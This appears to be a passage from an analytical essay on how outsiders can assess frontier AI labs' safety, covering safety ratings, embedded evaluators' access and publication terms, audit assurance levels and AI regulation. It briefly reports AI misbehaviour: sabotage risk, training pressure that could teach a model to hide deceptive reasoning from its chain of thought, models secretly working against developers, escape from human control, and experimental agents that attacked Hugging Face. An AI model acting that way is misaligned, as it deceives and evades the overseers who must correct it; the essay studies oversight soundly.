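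Leaving the domain out has the same effect as giving each lab a security grade equal to its average in the other six. Anthropic in effect gets 2.66 for security, and Meta gets 1.32. Labs that do well elsewhere may also protect their weights well, but the Institute has no evidence about that and doesn't claim to.

A range matters more when more is missing. If two domains were unseen instead of one, such as security and how boards behave when a release is in doubt, even Anthropic's lead over Meta would no longer be certain. To catch up, Meta would need close to an A+ in both and Anthropic an F in both, which is hard to believe.

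The ranges above allow for any combination of grades, including implausible ones, but a reader who knows a little about security can narrow them. One newsletter estimates that the frontier labs are at roughly SL3. If that is right, their security grades probably don't differ much. If the four grades are within one point of each other (a B and a C, for instance), the published order stands, because even the closest pair, OpenAI and DeepMind, would need a difference of 1.62 points to swap places. This is a decent reason to think the ranking is roughly right, but it depends on an informed guess that outsiders can't check.

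### Is silence a fault?

Raters have a good defense for marking down labs that keep their practices private. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that they think companies should document publicly. They argue that if a detailed commitment exposes a company to legal liability, that is the kind of accountability frameworks exist to provide. Governments and customers rely on these frameworks, so a lab that writes nothing down has failed them even if it behaves well in private.

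The ratings are also evidence against the claim that more openness isn't feasible. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from existing frameworks, including its rivals', would score 51%, almost three times the median. On risk governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

The second defence is that grades change behaviour. The Future of Life Institute wants to counter the profit motive by making safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies feel reputational pressure. The best evidence comes from Stanford, which in 2024 began asking companies to submit reports on their own transparency. Fourteen did. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58.

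The effect didn't last, and in 2025 the average fell to about 40. It fell partly because the Stanford team changed the indicators and set a higher bar for several of them. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, also reports that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power it had used for training. It did not do so in 2025 but still finished third.

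Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of Wan et al.'s table. Wan et al. suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a rating can push a lab to avoid the bottom, but it does much less to get the leading labs to make the hardest disclosures. A low rank didn't seem to bother xAI, which failed to return the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

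The objection to these grades is that people will read them as measurements of safety. The Institute's own presentation encourages this. Its web page describes ratings on "key safety and security domains", though the index leaves out the security of model weights. The Institute says the index should help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments, but it also has to assume that official reports are true, which makes empty commitments hard to recognise. News stories simplify the ratings further. The eWeek headline *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the grade without the limitations.

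The ratings disagree more than they should if they all measured safety. The Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, and AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios in more detail and DeepMind's uses more phrases like "if deemed necessary". OpenAI came second with both the Institute and SaferAI, but in Stanford's index it was in the bottom two of the six companies scored every year. Stelling and colleagues say that such ratings complement one another by measuring different things. That seems right, but it also means that none of them measures safety as a whole.

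Anthropic ranks above OpenAI, Google and Meta in all three of the more recent ratings. Three ratings are better evidence than one, but these are not independent. The raters read many of the same documents, and the Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI. If Anthropic writes more and better documents than its rivals, all three would rank it first whether or not it is the safest.

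The Institute could answer much of the objection by adding a "Security of weights" row to its scorecard and entering "not enough public evidence" for every company. It already grades Information Sharing separately, so it could penalise labs there for what they don't disclose, without guessing at what they do in private. A lab that wanted a grade in the new row would have to let someone test its security and publish the result.

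## What evaluators with inside access may see and publish

A few evaluators see more than the documents that raters work from. Since the summer of 2025, labs have let some of them read unredacted reports, question staff and, from October 2026, work in the labs' offices. Their right to publish has grown more slowly than their access, and a lab may offer the same evaluator different terms for different pieces of work.

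### A review that relied on good faith

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on the redactions Anthropic planned. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion and included a frank appendix on how the two organisations worked together.

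From 20 August a small METR team could read the unredacted report and a critique of it by a separate team inside Anthropic. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, since such a penalty could teach it to stop writing those thoughts down. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

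METR wanted to check these answers against the beliefs of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. That is very little evidence, though METR deserves credit for stating the number.

In the most useful exchange, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody seems to have tried to mislead METR. But if Anthropic had wanted to hide the pressure, it could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had difficulty disproving it.

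Anthropic also gave METR an estimate of how much more effective compute it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. The estimate mattered because a big increase would have made a jump in ability more likely. On METR's advice, the public report mentioned that METR had seen the estimate. METR could not directly verify it, so readers knew only that METR had received an estimate and found it reassuring.

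METR thought the redactions were justified on balance, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. Under their nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's own document before publication and made no changes. METR understood informally that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions.

When METR announced the review, it said it often had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its own practices would not work if a developer tried to game the process. That mattered less for Opus 4 than it would today, because METR thought Opus 4 was too limited to pose much danger even if some of Anthropic's answers were wrong.

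### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models and combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR ran the pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote each company a private report. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval.

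METR also published the weaknesses of the arrangement:

- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report.
- Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment.
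- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR said its need to keep good relations with the companies had influenced these choices. The report does not identify which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

Letting companies leave without the public knowing could do the most to make the public report misleading. Suppose 100 labs join an evaluation, and 20 of them have a serious problem that it would reveal. If 12 of those 20 leave, along with 8 of the other 80, the report covers 80 labs, 8 of which have the problem. Readers would think that 10% of labs have it, when the true figure is 20%. In METR's actual pilot, nobody outside knows whether a fifth company joined and left. If exits were public, readers would rightly be suspicious of the labs that left, since 60% of them have the problem in this example. Companies would then have a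 reason not to join, which is presumably why METR offered to keep exits quiet.

Leaving out weakly supported accusations is good practice. It biases a report only if weakly supported praise stays in, and readers can't check that without seeing the drafts.

### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

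OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted that concern about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

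I think this worry is legitimate, because the next lab with an incident may not call in outside evaluators. It is also a reason to assume such a report is slightly gentler than it would be if the evaluators had nothing to lose. An evaluator can change what a busy reader takes from a report without leaving out any facts, by changing the emphasis.

### The dispute over who controls the report

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month the leading labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump that includes independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work.

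In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of these people said the ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

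Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

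The sources were anonymous, but the replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic openly said that newcomers need its approval. A contract that Reuters saw also barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Ordinary suppliers sign similar terms, but outsiders rely on evaluators to tell them whether a lab's models are dangerous.

The labs' fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information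 to a small group within METR.

Security measures don't settle the harder part of the dispute, which is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model would interest a competitor and help an evaluator judge whether the model is likely to be much more capable than the last one.

Evaluators' minimum conditions, set out in a public letter, are independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October METR also proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff. The labs were reportedly considering having a company employee sit in on evaluators' work. This might prevent a leak, but few staff would criticise their managers in front of that person.

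### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not release everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
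| 1 | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff see | Much the same as tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier, with six staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can only require redactions in narrow categories, which the two sides set in advance, according to the French technology site Clubic.

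Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Withholding architecture causes the most difficulty for safety, because a model's design can determine whether anyone can read its reasoning. Anthropic worries that evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it told evaluators that it would generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justified it.

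METR's embedded staff work in isolation from their colleagues. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer people at METR can catch the team's mistakes.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A new evaluator does have to show that it can keep secrets, but Anthropic both approves first-tier reports and decides who moves up, so an evaluator that wants more access has two reasons to soften its criticism.

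METR's assessment of the speed of research at Anthropic, published in November, was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said, according to ETV Bharat. METR did the work under older terms, which let Anthropic redact much more than the third tier does. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. Readers of a METR report on Anthropic therefore have to look up which terms applied.

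### An evaluator that is also a business partner

Anthropic announced on 18 September that it had chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought this year, leads the work, which covers attacking the models to find weaknesses, testing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

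Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out. The evaluators' letter says that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab it assesses, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may technically pass that test, since it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run the joint business would not want their colleagues to publish something damaging to Anthropic.

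An evaluator paid by the company it examines can still be useful. Listed companies pay their own financial auditors, but American law limits what else those auditors can sell them, because Congress concluded after the Enron scandal that consulting fees had compromised some auditors. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluations, which would remove part of the conflict of interest.

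Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Accenture's terms were still under discussion when Anthropic announced the partnership. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage and had narrower access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives its four outside organisations separate tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

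Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

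Transluce has described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace.

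Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters more because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. If Transluce had been at OpenAI in June and found the danger, the restriction could have kept it from telling the public.

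Transluce will give the complete report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is outside the company's management and can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Because the evaluator reports to it directly, the committee depends less on OpenAI's managers to learn of warning signs, although the public still has to trust the committee to act.

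Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo researchers to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI limits their access to agreed claims, models and periods, and chooses which employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically impractical, endanger security or reveal intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. When unfavourable material also falls under one of these exceptions, outsiders can't verify why OpenAI withheld it.

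Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

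Asking OpenAI for confirmation protects it from rumours and misunderstandings, and one mistaken engineer could do a company real harm. But it also tells OpenAI that someone in a small group of approved employees has talked about the monitor. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who say their outside contacts were part of the reason, so an engineer might reasonably decide to say nothing.

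These terms are weaker than Altman's September pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it doesn't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI cited the White House accord, not the pledge, when announcing the programme. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Who holds the keys

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can end it |
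| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Anthropic | METR, which takes no payment | Anthropic set the task, METR the follow-up questions | Anthropic, by sharing nothing more |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | METR planned it and the companies chose to join | METR; the companies gave free access to models | METR, within what each company shared | Any company, silently, until it approved material for release |
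| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, which says it takes no money from major labs | METR, outside the closed categories | Anthropic, unless an unpublished contract term prevents it |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for the first phase | Still under discussion in September | Anthropic, as the client |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Both, with OpenAI deciding on extra requests | Ends after six weeks; OpenAI controls access throughout |

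The lab chose the evaluator in four of the five cases, and in the fifth it chose whether to take part. No law requires any of these labs to keep an embedded evaluator. METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious pressure, but it still needs the labs' permission for much of its work. METR also acknowledges in *Featured Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

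Critics also question METR's independence for reasons other than money. Clubic reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and others think METR is too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. A shared outlook could make METR too trusting of Anthropic, but it could also make METR exaggerate the dangers of AI, which Anthropic might not welcome. Adding an evaluator with different assumptions would help more than arguing about the direction of METR's bias.

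### How much can six people see?

Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted by Global Security Mag, welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined practice. Six researchers would struggle to keep up with an employee's normal flow of documents while also designing their own tests.

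His point is easy to put into numbers. If a team reads a random 5% of a lab's incident records, and a problem appears in *n* of them, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − 0.95^*n*

A problem that shows up in 30 records has about a 79% chance of reaching the team, while one that shows up in 3 has a 14% chance. A small team is therefore quite good at finding recurring problems but poor at finding a single unusual event, which might matter most.

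Evaluators can choose what to read by searching records, using AI to sort them, and asking employees where to look. Asking employees may be the greatest advantage of inside access. The METR team did not need to read everything to notice gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, but it did need OpenAI to supply the missing material.

Even an evaluator with enough staff and full access may lack a reliable way to judge the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), speaking for herself and not METR, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Readers must then rely mostly on the evaluators' judgement.

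Despite these limits, inside evaluators provide the best evidence outsiders have about the labs. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a false assurance about training, and its visits to OpenAI produced transcripts the company had not at first supplied. METR also told the public that Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up. Someone reading only published documents could not have done any of this. Because nearly all the pressures on these evaluators encourage leniency, a finding against a lab deserves more weight than an equally confident finding in its favour.

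The evidence also covers only the labs that agree to provide it. The embedded programmes are at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google and Meta took part in the spring pilot. A lab with more to hide has more reason to decline, so outsiders cannot assume that labs without evaluators resemble those with them.

METR tentatively planned to repeat its company-wide assessment in late 2026. It named the four participants in the first report, so outsiders can at least ask why if one is missing from the next.

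## What audits and inspection rights could settle, and what they could not

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because those companies let them in. Some governments now have inspection powers that don't depend on a company's permission, and others are preparing them. How much these powers will settle for outsiders depends on how deeply inspectors look and whether the facts in question leave a record.

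### Four levels of assurance

An audit is an independent check of a lab's claims against a standard, using records the public can't see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors always state how much confidence their findings deserve, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes the audit, not the lab, so an auditor could establish at the highest level that a lab's safeguards are poor.

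| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | When Brundage and colleagues thought it feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements and a few interviews | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
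| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records down to the hardware; surprise inspections by several separately chosen teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

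Suppose a lab claims that it ran all its biology tests before a release and that the model stayed below its danger threshold. An AAL-1 auditor would read the lab's report, question a few staff and run some tests of its own. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the lab's tests, read the release checklist and confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor would watch major training runs as they happened and would probably notice a second, untested model. At AAL-4, the auditor would not have to rely on the lab's logs, because the hardware would produce records that the lab could not alter undetected.

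Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. Companies that sign leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford this, so the obstacles are the shortage of qualified people, the lab's fear of leaks, and the tools needed for the highest levels, which don't yet work on large models.

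"Frontier AI Auditing" says that frontier auditing in its full sense did not exist at the end of 2025. The nearest thing was a handful of outside reviews, and the paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those whose systems came within three months of the best at some point in the past year. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but recommends pilots of both, partly because a US-China agreement would need checks that neither side could fool.

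METR's later work at Anthropic, between August and October 2026, lasted months and drew on internal data, documents and interviews, which puts it closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But METR was studying how fast research was speeding up. An AAL-2 finding about the company would also have to cover how Anthropic protects its model weights and decides on releases.

An invented example shows what each level of audit can establish. Of 200 labs, 100 have sound safeguards and always pass an audit. Another 80 have bad safeguards but don't know it, and the remaining 20 know theirs are bad and hide it.

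| Level | Mistaken labs that still pass (of 80) | Deceiving labs that still pass (of 20) | Chance that a lab which passed is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | 56 | 20 | 57% |
| AAL-2 | 20 | 18 | 72% |
| AAL-3 | 4 | 5 | 92% |
| AAL-4 | 1 | 1 | 98% |

On these numbers, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 screens out most of the mistaken labs but hardly any of the deceptive ones, whose share of the unsound labs that pass rises from about a quarter to nearly half. A clean AAL-2 report is therefore good evidence that a lab is not careless, but much weaker evidence that it is not lying.

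### Who can compel evidence, and from when

The European Commission has the strongest inspection powers now in force. The EU's AI Act has required companies to document their general-purpose models since August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on sale by then. Developers of the riskiest models must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

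The AI Office can first require a company to produce documents and explanations, and warn it of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask for access to the model and its source code, and fine a company that refuses. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

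The Commission used these powers within a month, but accounts of what it did differ. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mondaq says one set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. But Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies on safety and security. Outsiders can't easily resolve this discrepancy, because the Commission has not named the recipients. A request also doesn't mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

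On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it need not rely only on what companies tell it. Until those are ready, it resembles an AAL-1 auditor in relying on companies' own accounts, though it can fine them for lying.

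The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble suggests that a model used only internally can fall outside them, and this is where outsiders most need help. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which should help with the early stages of a model that the lab later sells. A lab could still argue that the Commission has no authority over experimental models the lab never intends to sell, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

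SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will make Illinois the first American state to require yearly outside audits. A large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first becomes large enough to qualify, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor must get unredacted versions of everything the lab publishes under the law, and other material reasonably necessary for the audit. But the lab may forbid copying, limit note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

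The full audit report goes to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and the public gets a redacted summary. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the safety framework that the auditor checks must cover the protection of model weights. This could become the first regular, mandatory outside check on weight security at American labs. But the lab chooses its auditor, and the auditor will check whether the lab kept its own promises, so a lab that promised little could pass easily.

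TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is partly right. Any competent auditor with the logs can determine whether a lab ran the tests listed in its framework, but whether the lab assessed a risk well enough is a judgement on which honest experts could disagree. Illinois's law mostly requires auditors to check facts, whereas a federal bill would require them to make such judgements.

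That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would place greater duties on larger developers. The government would license competing organisations to review frontier models, and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. These organisations would judge whether the lab had adequately mitigated catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for this approach, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

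Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December as part of a larger package. If the bill passed in its July form, federal rules would replace the Illinois law too, and the audits that law requires might never begin.

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards of independence, according to CIO Dive. An earlier draft of AB 1405, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also barred conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and required a state agency to handle reports of misconduct. Rules like these don't give auditors access to a lab, but they would make it harder for a lab to present a friendly consultant as an independent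 auditor.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Its investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders may learn nothing unless it sues, settles or publishes a report.

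| Source of power | From when | What it can require | Who sees the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Documents, answers, access to models | Commission officials |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | A yearly audit with unredacted material | The auditor; two state offices get the full report, the public a redacted summary |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Standards for the people who do the checking | Depends on the assessment |
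| FRONTIER Act | Not yet law | Review by a licensed organisation | Depends on the final text |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigation confirmed 30 September 2026 | Documents and testimony | Its staff, unless a case becomes public |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nothing | Whoever the companies choose |

The White House accord ranks last. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls and an external auditor, but the Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. A company could appoint a serious auditor, a weak one, or none. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to the signature and more to the auditor's name, terms and published findings, once these exist.

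### The six criteria under a full audit

Yudkowsky's six criteria are harder to meet than any of these laws because they test whether a project deserves trust, not just whether it followed its own plan. The table assumes an auditor with roughly AAL-3 access, which no outsider has yet had at any frontier lab.

| Criterion | What public documents show | What an audit of records would add | What would stay open |
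| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Who holds the votes; some disputes, years later | What leaders told the board, whose advice they overruled, why releases slipped | How they would act under greater pressure |
| Research closure | What the lab publishes; a few leaks | Who had access to which ideas, and how the lab screens staff | What people remember and repeat after they leave |
| Strong operational security | Certificates and general descriptions | The controls in place, the number of copies of the weights, results of break-in tests | Thefts that left no trace; whether a leading state would succeed |
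| Common good commitment | Mission statements and legal form | Budgets, bonus rules, the reasons recorded for hard decisions | Whether anyone means it |
| Alignment mindset | Research papers, test results | How often safety staff stopped something, and how much computing power they received | Whether their ideas are deep enough, and whether an inspector could tell |
| Requisite resources | Spending and computing contracts | Actual computing power, talent and unpublished results | The size of the lead over rivals nobody has audited |

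Access to internal records would help a great deal in checking how a lab's leaders make decisions. At OpenAI, Helen Toner asked for the documents and found out how many changes to GPT-4 the joint safety board had approved. An auditor could do the same for every release, compare what the chief executive told the board with what staff had told him, and count how often he rejected the safety panel's advice. WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents at OpenAI, so such an audit is feasible, though it would cover only decisions already made.

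An outsider can learn something about a lab's future decisions from its past ones, provided that those were costly. Suppose firm leaders hold back a dangerous model 80% of the time, and weak leaders 30%. An auditor who finds that a lab faced this choice twice and held back both times can multiply the odds that its leaders are firm by (0.8/0.3)², or about 7, which raises a 50% probability to 88%. But weak leaders might hold back 70% of the dangerous models that wouldn't have earned much, in which case two such refusals would raise the probability only to 57%. The public can't tell which kind of refusal it is seeing, but an auditor could by reading the revenue forecasts the board had when it decided.

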